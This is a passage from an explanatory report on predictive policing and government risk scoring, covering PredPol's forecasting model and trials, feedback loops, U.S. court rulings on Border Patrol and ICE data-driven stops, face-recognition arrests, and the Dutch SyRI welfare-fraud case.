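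In 2025 the public learned that Britain's Ministry of Justice had also been researching how to predict who would commit homicide. The Chicago evaluators had already explained why this is hard. If police can pick out groups in which one person in 100,000 will kill, a model that finds groups in which six in 100,000 will is six times as good. But officers would still have to intervene with 100,000 people to reach those six.

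At a British workshop described in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026), 15 police officers, 11 community representatives and 4 academics rated 13 uses of AI in mixed groups. All four groups that rated the profiling of individuals for risk judged it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself more than to how well it might work. Every group rated forecasts of where crime will happen as medium risk. Three groups rated predicting who will become a victim as medium risk, and two judged it unacceptable. Most participants came through a police programme on racial equality, so they do not represent either the police or the public.

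The EU has banned predicting crime from profiling alone, but Britain is outside the EU and relies mainly on voluntary guidance. British central government departments must publish how and why they use algorithmic tools, but police forces don't have to, and by 2025 they had published only two such records. People scored by a British force would therefore probably be no more likely to find out than the people on Chicago's list.

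## Forecasting crime by place: PredPol

Chicago and Pasco County scored people, but many other police forces forecast where crime will happen and send patrols there. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, created the best-known software for this, PredPol, by adapting an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks, and released it in 2011. Its forecasts don't identify individuals, so nobody gets notice of them, even though police may stop people for being in a forecast area.

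### Crimes as aftershocks

After a burglary, the risk of another one close by rises for a while and then fades. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how the software uses this pattern. It divides a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimates a rate of crime for each:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in box n at time t, and μₙ is the box's steady background rate. The sum adds a term for each earlier crime that police recorded there, at time tᵢ. Each crime initially raises the rate by θω, and the increase shrinks at a speed set by ω. Over time, each crime sets off θ further crimes on average.

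Suppose θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. One box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, about seven a year, and had burglaries two days ago and ten days ago. The more recent burglary adds 0.02 × e^(−0.2), or 0.016, and the older one adds 0.02 × e^(−1), or 0.007. The box's rate today is therefore about 0.044, more than double its background rate. A box with a background rate of 0.04 and no recent crime ranks below it today but will rank above it in two days if neither has another crime. The chance of a crime today in the higher-ranked box is only about 4%.

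The software estimates the background rates, θ, and ω from the past year's records. Since nobody can observe which crimes were aftershocks, it starts with guesses for these values, calculates the probability that each crime was an aftershock, uses those probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

In the Los Angeles trials, the program ran before dawn and put the 20 highest-ranked boxes for each shift on a map. At roll call, officers received a printout of the map with the nearest cross streets. Commanders encouraged them to "get in the box" when they had time and let them decide what to do there. The boxes could move every shift but mostly stayed put. In one division, 97% were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later, so the same residents could see extra patrols for weeks.

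### Stopped in a high-crime area

A resident of one of those blocks has little to contest. The data are other people's crime reports, so she has no file to correct. The formula is public, but that doesn't help her if she doesn't know that her street was in a box on a given day. If an officer stops her, she can explain that she is walking home, but that doesn't refute the forecast, which was about the street and not about her.

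Legal challenges are most likely to arise in criminal trials, because a defendant can ask a judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful stop. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that journalists asked 38 police departments that had used PredPol to name an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast. None could, and the national associations of defence lawyers and prosecutors could not recall such a case going to trial. Forecasts may rarely lead to arrests, but police may also have no reason to record the connection when they do.

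American judges have probably come closest to the question in *United States v. Curry* (2020), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about police patrols in Richmond, Virginia. The case did not involve PredPol. One night in September 2017, four officers were patrolling the Creighton Court public housing development, where six shootings and two homicides had occurred in three months. They heard gunshots and within 35 seconds reached a field where several men were walking. They had no description of a suspect. One officer told Billy Curry to put up his hands and lift his shirt, and after a struggle police found a revolver on the ground. Prosecutors charged Curry with possessing a gun as a convicted felon.

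Police normally need reasonable suspicion of a particular person before stopping them. The government conceded that it had none about Curry but argued that the emergency excused the stop. Nine of the fifteen judges disagreed. They held that an emergency can justify stops without individual suspicion if police know of a specific crime and confine the stops to a limited area, and that these officers had met neither condition. The majority also refused to give special weight to the recent shootings, because doing so would give people in Creighton Court weaker protection from searches based merely on where they lived.

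Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, called the ruling a "gut-punch to predictive policing". He argued that the officers arrived so fast because Richmond sent patrols where it expected crime. Such patrols get there sooner but know less when they arrive, and he thought cities should be free to make that trade-off. He cited a review in which 20 of 25 tests of "hot spot" policing, which concentrates patrols on small high-crime areas, found significant reductions in crime.

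Three judges in the majority answered him separately. Judge Thacker called predictive policing "little more than racial profiling writ large". Judge Wynn warned that patrols produce data that seem to confirm the forecast. Chief Judge Gregory took the narrower view that police may use forecasts to decide which neighbourhoods to patrol, but must respect the usual limits on what they do to people there.

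Gregory's distinction fits the case best. By the court's account, the officers were in Creighton Court because of recent shootings, which a police chief could have noticed without software. The ruling doesn't prohibit forecasts, but police can't use them in place of suspicion of a particular person. It doesn't settle how much a forecast can add to weak suspicion. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2000 that being in a high-crime area is not enough for a stop, but that running from police in such an area can be. A map of forecast boxes could make many more streets count as high-crime areas.

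Curry got a ruling because he was facing prosecution and had evidence to exclude. Officers had stopped other men in the field too, and anyone they searched and found nothing illegal on would have had to file his own lawsuit to get a ruling.

### Do the forecasts work?

The developers ran their own tests in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three others were on its advisory board. First they had the software and a police crime analyst each choose 20 boxes per shift, and counted the share of crimes that fell inside when officers were not acting on that set of boxes:

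| Area | Software | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |

The software did better everywhere, and the boxes covered only 0.11% of Maidstone and 1.3% of Southwest Los Angeles. But most boxes had no crime. In Southwest, roughly 4,700 of the software's boxes contained 46 crimes in total, or about one per hundred boxes.

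Mohler and colleagues then tested whether patrolling the boxes reduced crime. In three Los Angeles divisions, over a total of 510 days, they chose at random each day whether officers would get the software's boxes or the analyst's. Officers did not know the boxes came from two sources. On software days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a 7.4% reduction. The effect on analyst days was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

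The 7.4% figure is relative to no patrol in the boxes, not to patrols the analyst chose. The gap between software and analyst was about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 0.7, so the trial does not show that patrolling the software's boxes prevented more crime than patrolling the analyst's. Patrol time also wasn't random. Officers visited boxes when they were free, which would have been less often on days with a lot of crime, so some link between more patrol and less crime would appear even if the patrols prevented nothing.

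The Markup later checked the software in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Its journalists compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with reported crimes, leaving out the few boxes that police cars had entered, so deterrence could not explain a miss. Fewer than 100 forecasts, under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type during the shift. For burglary, the match rate was 0.1%. A police captain said the department hardly used the software, which had cost $20,500 in its first year.

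A low hit rate was almost inevitable. The software issued about 80 forecasts a day, and Plainfield never had more than 22 reported crimes in one day, so even a perfect forecaster could have been right on little more than a quarter of its forecasts. The developers counted the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes, whereas The Markup counted the share of boxes that had a crime. Police deciding where to park a car may reasonably prefer the first measure. The second matters more to residents because it shows how often officers arrive expecting a crime that doesn't happen.

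### How a feedback loop starts

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. An officer who visits either one finds a crime on one visit in ten. Police used to patrol North more, so it has 60 recorded crimes and South has 40. Each day, the city now sends its one officer to North or South in proportion to their recorded crimes.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
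| Recorded crimes at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Visits in the next 100 days | 60 | 40 |
| New crimes found | 6 | 4 |
| Recorded crimes afterwards | 66 | 44 |

North still has 60% of the records. The new data seem to confirm the old, although they only reflect where the officer went. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that in this situation the final split depends only on the starting records and luck, so the city never learns that the districts are alike.

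Suppose instead that the true rates differ slightly, and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to North and 11% of visits to South. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from South is 0.11 × 40 / (0.10 × 60 + 0.11 × 40), or 42%, which is more than South's 40% share of the records. The chance stays above South's share as that share grows, so the share keeps rising, on average, until nearly every patrol goes to South, even though South has only 52% of the crime.

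With one officer, this would take a very long time. After 26 years of daily visits, South's share would have risen on average from 40% to only about 46%, because each new record changes the share less as the total grows. The loop runs faster when police find several crimes a day and old records drop out, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with drug-crime data from two Oakland districts. After 1,000 simulated days, all patrols were going to the busier district, which had about 57% of the two districts' estimated drug use.

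They propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often police visit each district. In the first example, the city would keep 40% of North's six new crimes and 60% of South's four. Each district would then add 2.4 records, so the records would correctly show equal crime.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although national survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. The algorithm would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols found 20% more crime wherever they went, its predictions that crime was concentrated in those places grew steadily stronger.

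The main objection is that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. The Los Angeles trials covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves, so the records depend less on where officers go. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that residents' reports are also uneven and that the feedback loop would appear even with accurate starting data. Simulations by Ensign and colleagues partly support both sides. When residents' reports made up half the data, patrols came closer to the true split of crime but still missed it.

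Patrols can also lower a box's forecast by deterring burglars, so that fewer burglaries are recorded there. Mohler and colleagues acknowledged that their formula leaves out this effect, and suggested adding patrol times to it. How strong either effect was in practice remains unclear, because few police forces released records of where their officers went.

### Fair shares of policing

In 2021 The Markup, working with the news site Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million real forecasts for 38 American cities and counties. Gizmodo had found the forecasts on an unsecured server. In 20 of these places, most white residents lived in neighbourhoods that the software targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 places, the most targeted neighbourhoods had a disproportionate share of low-income households.

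Those figures alone don't show that the forecasts were wrong, since poorer neighbourhoods may have more of those crimes. The company had already seen research, led by one of its founders, suggesting that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. The company's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

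The philosopher Duncan Purves argues that the charge of biased data is often inconclusive for crimes such as car theft. The victim usually doesn't see the thief, so the thief's race cannot affect the decision to report the theft. In a Cato Institute survey, Black and Hispanic Americans were also less likely than white Americans to say they would definitely report a violent crime, so reports might understate crime where they live. But a federal study cited by The Markup found that Black and Latino victims were more likely than white victims to report crimes. The direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, and it may differ between cities and between crimes.

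Purves thinks critics should also ask who bears the burdens. Even if a forecast is accurate, acting on it could subject innocent people in some neighbourhoods to extra stops and surveillance in order to reduce crime across the city. Defenders reply that those neighbourhoods gain the most when crime falls. Purves answers that people may refuse a risky intervention meant for their own good, and that if they do, its benefits to them no longer justify it. On this view, using forecasts to direct police is fair only if the people in the targeted neighbourhoods agree to it.

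This places the dispute with the communities themselves, as Wilkinson wanted, but it sets a higher standard than a decision by the city government. It is also hard to put into practice because neighbours disagree. A shopkeeper who has had three burglaries may want the patrols that a teenager on the same block dreads, and neither can refuse them alone. A public vote would at least require the police to tell residents that they use forecasts.

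### After PredPol

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in spring 2020, and that June Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Oakland's council banned it in January 2021. The Los Angeles police chief said the department dropped PredPol because of the budget, and an inspector general had been unable to establish whether the software reduced crime.

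PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and prepared to close at the end of 2023 without announcing it publicly. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's forecasting code, but it had owned HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, since 2018.

Cities can also use forecasts to change places without sending more police. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers compared assaults with land use and found that many happened in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to choose sites for affordable homes, and community groups turned other lots into well-lit green spaces. Residents have much less reason to demand a hearing over a new park than over extra police patrols.

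Kent's police stopped using PredPol in 2018, but forecasting by place has spread in Britain. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that 32 British forces had used such forecasting, compared with 11 that had used tools to assess individuals. That August the government announced funding for an interactive map of England and Wales to predict where knife crime and other offences will occur, which it wants working by 2030.

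## Stops and raids prompted by algorithms in the United States, 2025 and 2026

PredPol directed officers to places, and the officers decided whom to stop there. Federal agencies also use data to pick out particular cars, drivers and addresses, and they often ask local police to make the stop. The driver may never learn that anyone made a prediction.

### What police need before a stop

Under the Fourth Amendment, police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, meaning specific facts that suggest this particular person is involved in a crime. To arrest someone, or to search a car without consent, they need probable cause, meaning facts that make it fairly likely that the person committed a crime or that the search will turn up evidence of one. Judges also require probable cause before they issue a warrant. Neither standard is a percentage. Both protect people because officers have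 to state their facts, and a judge can decide whether they were enough.

Travel patterns can be among the facts that justify a stop. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop of Andrew Sokolow, who had flown from Honolulu to Miami, a 20-hour round trip, and stayed only 48 hours. He had also paid $2,100 in cash for two tickets and travelled under a name that did not match his telephone listing. These details fitted a standard profile of drug couriers, but the Court did not object to that, because the agents could list the facts and a judge could weigh them.

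Police can usually avoid this test on the road. In 1996 the Court held that officers who see a traffic violation may stop the car, whatever their real motive, and officers who follow a car for a few miles will often see one. In 2015 it ruled that police may not hold the driver for longer than the ticket takes unless they have reasonable suspicion of something else. But they may ask for permission to search, and many drivers agree.

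### Flagging cars by their routes

Tau and Burke (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, that the U.S. Border Patrol monitors the journeys of millions of drivers. Cameras photograph passing cars, and software records each license plate with the place and time. The agency uses these records to work out what it calls "patterns of life", and an algorithm flags unusual ones for an agent to look at. Agents have stopped people for driving on back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border region. The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

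Some of the Border Patrol's license plate readers sit inside orange traffic barrels. One near Phoenix was more than 120 miles from Mexico, and others watch roads around Detroit. The Border Patrol can also use the Drug Enforcement Administration's plate readers, and for a time it had access to at least 1,600 more in 22 states through Flock Safety, a private company. Federal grants help local police buy plate readers and pay for overtime spent on the Border Patrol's priorities. Congress allocated $450 million for these grants over four years.

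When a driver's route looks suspicious, federal agents can ask local police to stop the car. Police call these "whisper" or "wall" stops, because the local officer's stated reason hides the federal one. This is a form of parallel construction, in which investigators who want to conceal the source of a lead find a second way to get the same evidence and report only that one.

### From the tip to the courtroom

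In 2022 federal agents asked sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, around San Antonio, to stop Alek Schott. The agents knew that he had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the Mexican border, and met a colleague there in the morning before they drove together to a business meeting.

Deputy Joel Babb, who made the stop, later testified that under the Texas Traffic Code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". The deputies kept Schott at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Babb said, "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

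Babb could say little about the prediction itself. He testified that federal agents watch travel patterns through plate scans and other technology, and that they "have a lot of toys". Tau and Burke do not establish whether software or an agent first noticed Schott's car. Babb didn't know either, so he could not have explained the suspicion to Schott during the stop.

Schott learned about the tip because he sued, which most drivers would not have done. His lawyers came from the Institute for Justice, which also challenged the Pasco sheriff. Babb had belonged to a WhatsApp group in which deputies and federal agents exchanged tips. He had deleted the chat from his phone, but the lawyers recovered some of the messages. Babb also testified that his reports typically describe such stops as "subsequent to prior knowledge", which acknowledges another agency's tip without revealing much about it.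 The lawsuit was still pending in November 2025.

If Babb had found drugs, Schott would have gone before a judge in a criminal case, but he might still not have learned of the tip. The report would have given a traffic violation as the reason for the stop, and under the 1996 ruling the judge would not have had to ask about any other reason. In *Curry*, the patrol case from Richmond, the judges could rule on the lack of individual suspicion because the government admitted it. Former officials told the Associated Press that the Border Patrol had tried to keep its plate readers out of court documents and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about them.

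In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo at the Border Patrol's request, for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. He was carrying parcels to families in Mexico for a small trucking company. A search found no contraband, but he had thousands of dollars in cash, which his supervisor said came from customers. Police arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually gave up trying to keep the cash and the vehicle. His employer estimated the legal fees at $20,000.

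Nobody outside the agency can say how often the flags are right. One former agent told the Associated Press that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official knew of no successful seizure that came from plate patterns alone. Babb's remark, if it describes his department's searches in general, implies a success rate of about 10%. Courts would get a misleading picture even if all the records were truthful, because they mostly see cases in which the flag was correct. If police search ten flagged cars and find drugs in one, only that driver is likely to face a judge.

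### Flagging drivers by their money

404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (September 2026) described the Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams of the Border Patrol, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The teams study people's financial activity and pass names to local police. The people named are not suspects in any particular crime.

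One of them was Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. Police said they stopped him because something obstructed his licence plate, and he was later charged with driving under the influence. The New Republic reported that he learned the real reason during his case, from a document by Matthew Phelps, a Border Patrol agent on one of the teams. The technology blog Techdirt quotes the document's main claim, that government systems showed "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity".

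Unlike most people in his position, Olson found out, but the document gave him a conclusion and none of the transactions behind it. A man who sells a truck for cash and pays the money into his bank in several deposits could explain them with the bill of sale, but only if an officer asks about the deposits rather than his licence plate. It is also unclear how much of the work software does. Phelps wrote that he reviews databases himself, so the prediction may be largely an agent's judgement.

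The public does not know how the teams get financial records. Talking Points Memo reports that another Homeland Security agency used a PATRIOT Act power to ask financial institutions across the country for information without a warrant while investigating opposition groups. Nothing connects that request to the traffic stops. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment claim over their bank's records, so they have little constitutional protection in any case.

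### The government's reasons

Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, told the Associated Press that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that it uses them under strict policies and within the law. It declined to discuss operations, citing national security. A former official said agents had always learned from experience which routes smugglers use and then found a lawful reason to stop a car, and described the system as a more advanced version of that practice.

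When reporters asked for records in Texas, the agency argued that releasing them would help people avoid detection. This argument is stronger here than for most risk scores, because a smuggler who knew that short trips look suspicious could stay another night. Judges could still examine the method without revealing it to smugglers, by questioning police about the algorithm in private as they already do about confidential informants.

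Senator Ed Markey wrote to the agency in November 2025, after the Associated Press report, and warned of "a dangerous precedent for unchecked government power", as quoted in OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). He asked the agency to stop using the system at once, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm That Uncovered Federal Border Surveillance Scheme* (2025).

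### Do police need a warrant to look up someone's movements?

Drivers can also challenge the use of the records. If looking up a person's movements counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, police generally need a warrant for it, and a judge may exclude any evidence they find without one.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that police conducted a search when they acquired phone data from Google. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police had used a warrant to get data about every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery, which led them to Okello Chatrie. Crocker and Lynch (2026), writing for the advocacy group EFF in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data*, stressed that the ruling covers even short periods of tracking. Macdonald (2026) pointed out in *The Supreme Court just limited police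 access to your phone’s location trail* that it does not bar police from getting such data.

Lower courts disagree about tracking cars with plate readers. *Watch Footage of the Flock Search a Judge Ruled Unconstitutional* (Koebler, 2026) describes a case near Tulsa, Oklahoma, in which Deputy Freddie Alaniz saw a car with California plates and looked it up in the plate-reader databases while driving. He stopped the driver, Melissa Kyle, for changing lanes without signalling. With her in his patrol car, he asked about her trip and compared her answers with a map on his laptop. The map showed 79 sightings of the car in 30 days, about 50 of them from the few days she had rented it. The rest presumably showed where other people had driven it, which is a problem for any system that attributes all of a car's movements to its current driver.

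Alaniz told Kyle that, in his experience, people who make very short trips to California are carrying large amounts of drugs. Kyle refused a search, and he detained her. Police found more than 91 pounds (41 kg) of methamphetamine.

Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reports that Alaniz had entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the database search, though he knew only that the plate was Californian. Hill called the system a form of "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and held that people can reasonably expect not to live under it. Alaniz's prediction was right, but that did not justify the search, because the facts that justify a search have to come before it. Kyle could prove the order of events from video and the search logs. In a whisper stop, the federal agency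 would hold those logs, and a defendant could not use them without knowing they existed.

A month earlier, Judge Virginia Phillips, of a federal court in California, had ruled the other way, reasoning that a query of Flock's database is not a search and so requires neither a warrant nor probable cause. *No warrant, no suspicion, no problem* (Reason, 2026) criticised the decision as part of a wider pattern of courts exempting new technology. In October a California state court also dismissed a challenge to San Jose's network of nearly 500 cameras, according to *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026). EFF, which represents the groups that sued, plans to appeal.

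None of these rulings concerned a flag from the Border Patrol's software, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has also paid to use databases of plate scans and phone location histories, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Courts may treat purchased data differently from the records in *Chatrie*, which police demanded from Google under a warrant.

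### ELITE and the Oregon raids

ICE also uses software to choose where to make arrests. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes ELITE, a tool developed by Palantir. ELITE combines government and commercial data into files on people ICE might deport, shows those people on a map, and gives each address an "Address Confidence" score. According to a user guide obtained by 404 Media and quoted in a Poliverso repost, the tool is for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets".

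The tool came up in court because of an arrest in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. ICE detained a woman, whom court papers call M-J-M-A, and moved her to Tacoma, Washington, the same day. She asked a federal court to free her. ICE released her within days, but Judge Mustafa Kasubhai kept the case open and ordered the officers involved to testify in person. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* contains the docket and the orders.

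One officer testified that a raid under review had followed a lead from ELITE, which he described as "kind of like Google Maps". He said it showed how many people were living in an area and the likelihood of finding them there, but he did not know what data or evidence its recommendation was based on. Judge Kasubhai therefore could not learn the basis for the lead by questioning him, as a judge who doubts an informant's tip can by asking the officer how the informant knew.

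Agents also learn very little from an address score about the people they meet when they arrive. Suppose ELITE lists 15 targets in a housing complex with 200 residents, and each target has an 80% chance of living there. Agents can expect about 12 of the 15 to be residents. If they stop a resident at random in the car park, the chance that this person is a target is 12 in 200, or 6%. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that officers making street arrests used a face recognition tool as well as the map.

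Federal law lets immigration officers make an arrest without a warrant only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country illegally and is likely to escape before they can get a warrant. On 4 February 2026 Judge Kasubhai ordered ICE to stop making such arrests in Oregon unless the arresting agent first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape (Rush 2026, *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon*, Associated Press). In a longer opinion on 27 February the judge found a pattern of arrests without that step. The order covers everyone in Oregon whom ICE has arrested this way since September 2025 or arrests this way in the future, and it requires the government to report on its warrantless arrests every 30 days.

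ELITE's scores can't support the finding of escape risk that Kasubhai requires. If anything, a high address score is evidence against that risk, since it suggests that agents could get a warrant and find the person at the same address the next day.

The injunction puts the duty on the agent who makes the arrest, who cannot meet it by citing a map. Carnahan, reporting for Fox News, quotes the judge as saying that due process "calls for those who have great power to exercise great restraint". The injunction does not forbid ICE to use ELITE or require ICE to show people their entries. It is preliminary, and the government appealed in April.

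### A face match is not a prediction

A face recognition match identifies a person rather than predicting what he will do, so he can refute a false match with an alibi, as he could any other accusation. A flag on a car is closer to a prediction, because it is based on what other drivers on similar routes have done. But it is a claim about whether there are drugs in the car now, so Véliz's point that there is nothing yet to refute applies less to it than to a bail score. Drivers still can't answer the claim, because nobody tells them about it.

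Face recognition cases show what judges expect of an officer who relies on a machine's output. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the lawsuit *Osorio v. Kilmer* go ahead. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Meredith thought there was good reason to believe that no judge would have issued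 the arrest warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the case has not reached a verdict.

Under the ruling, police must find other evidence before an arrest and tell the judge who issues the warrant where the identification came from. The second requirement is hard to enforce when police conceal the source. In a brief described in NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), defence lawyers say that a detective left face recognition out of a warrant application and wrote only that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office that shares intelligence between agencies. They say the search had produced photos of several people.

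Detroit police jailed Porcha Woodruff for ten hours in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called this troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the warrant, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause (Insurance Journal, 2025). Detroit has since changed how it uses facial recognition.

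Laperruque quotes Congressman Bennie Thompson as saying that ICE officials described a match from their phone app, Mobile Fortify, as "definitive" and said that an officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts it. If that is the practice, a citizen whom the app misidentifies cannot count on being able to refute the match at the scene, even with a birth certificate in hand.

Meredith's reasoning should apply even more strongly to predictions. If police may not arrest a man merely because software identifies him as the person who committed a crime, they have even less reason to arrest him because it identifies him as similar to people who did. But the ruling concerns arrests, and a whisper stop needs only a traffic violation, so an officer who receives a tip like the one about Schott can still act on it without telling a judge.

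## Welfare fraud prediction in the Netherlands: SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government also used data to pick out suspects without telling them, in this case for welfare fraud. One of its tools, SyRI, linked files from many agencies to find people worth investigating. Another scored applications for childcare allowance so that the tax office could decide which ones to check. A court struck down the rules for SyRI in 2020 because nobody outside the government could examine how it worked. Parents who had to repay their childcare allowance at least knew how much the state wanted back and had a right to appeal, but until 2019 appealing seldom helped.

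### From linked files to a risk report

SyRI stands for Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"). Parliament gave it a legal basis from January 2014, but agencies had already been comparing files for years. In its judgment on SyRI, the Hague District Court (2020) mentions a 2005 project that used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. A claimant who says she lives alone but uses enough water for two may have an undeclared partner.

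The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, a list so broad that the judges could hardly think of any personal data it left out. The categories covered people's work, taxes, fines, property, homes, debts, pensions, benefits, permits and student finance, and whether they had to take part in a civic integration programme.

A project went through five steps:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax office, asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI for a particular purpose.
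2. They sent their files to a foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency, which joined them, replaced names and addresses with codes, and ran the data through a risk model.
3. The foundation restored the names of the people whom the model had flagged and sent their data to the ministry's inspectorate.
4. Analysts at the inspectorate went through these cases and chose the ones that deserved investigation.
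5. The minister sent a "risk report" on each of the chosen people to the bodies that had asked for the project. Police and prosecutors could request the reports too.

The State told the court that the model gave points for each indicator of fraud, with more points for less likely indicators, and compared the total with a cut-off. The score in the invented city works similarly. But the government published only a few examples of indicators, such as two benefit recipients who had registered at different addresses but lived together, or a person whose bank balance had grown exponentially in a year, which could come from hidden income or an inheritance.

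A risk report could not justify a penalty by itself, but it could stay in a register for two years. The minister had to announce each project in the Government Gazette, and people who asked could find out whether the register contained a report on them. But nobody had to tell people that SyRI had used their data or flagged them, so few would have had a reason to ask. Most would have learned of a report only through an investigation, if at all. The government also kept the model secret, arguing that people who knew the indicators would change their behaviour to avoid them.

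### Why the court struck SyRI down

A coalition of civil rights groups sued the State, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court a brief in their support. The American Society of International Law quotes his warning that SyRI threatened human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society".

The State replied that SyRI did not predict anything, but used a simple decision tree to compare existing records and look for contradictions. If that is right, Véliz's objection to predictions does not apply to SyRI, because whether two people live together is a fact about the present. The two people could produce a lease or call a neighbour as a witness, but only if they knew that a report existed and what it was about. The judges could not tell whether the State's description was accurate, because the State had refused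 to show the model to the judges as well.

The judges assessed SyRI under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life for a good reason, such as protecting public money, but must strike a fair balance between that aim and the harm to the people affected. The judges agreed with the State that fraud was a serious problem, that the government should use new technology against it, and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves.

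The judges held that the law did not strike a fair balance, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". A risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life even if no penalty followed. The law did not specify which facts indicated a higher risk, how the model combined them or how the inspectorate had tested it. They therefore found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a report.

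Secrecy also made it impossible to check for discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, including parts of Rotterdam and Haarlem, and the judges saw a risk that the model would link fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. They were not satisfied by the State's argument that its analysts removed false positives by hand, since the analysts' method was secret too. They also objected that each agency decided for itself which of its files a project needed, and that no independent body reviewed the whole collection beforehand.

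On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect for the groups that had sued or for the people whose interests they represent. Alston called the ruling a "clear victory". Winning it took organisations with lawyers. The court found the two individual claimants' claims inadmissible, so it never considered whether SyRI had treated a particular person wrongly.

The judges left several questions open:

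- They did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR, a question that a later section takes up in other cases.
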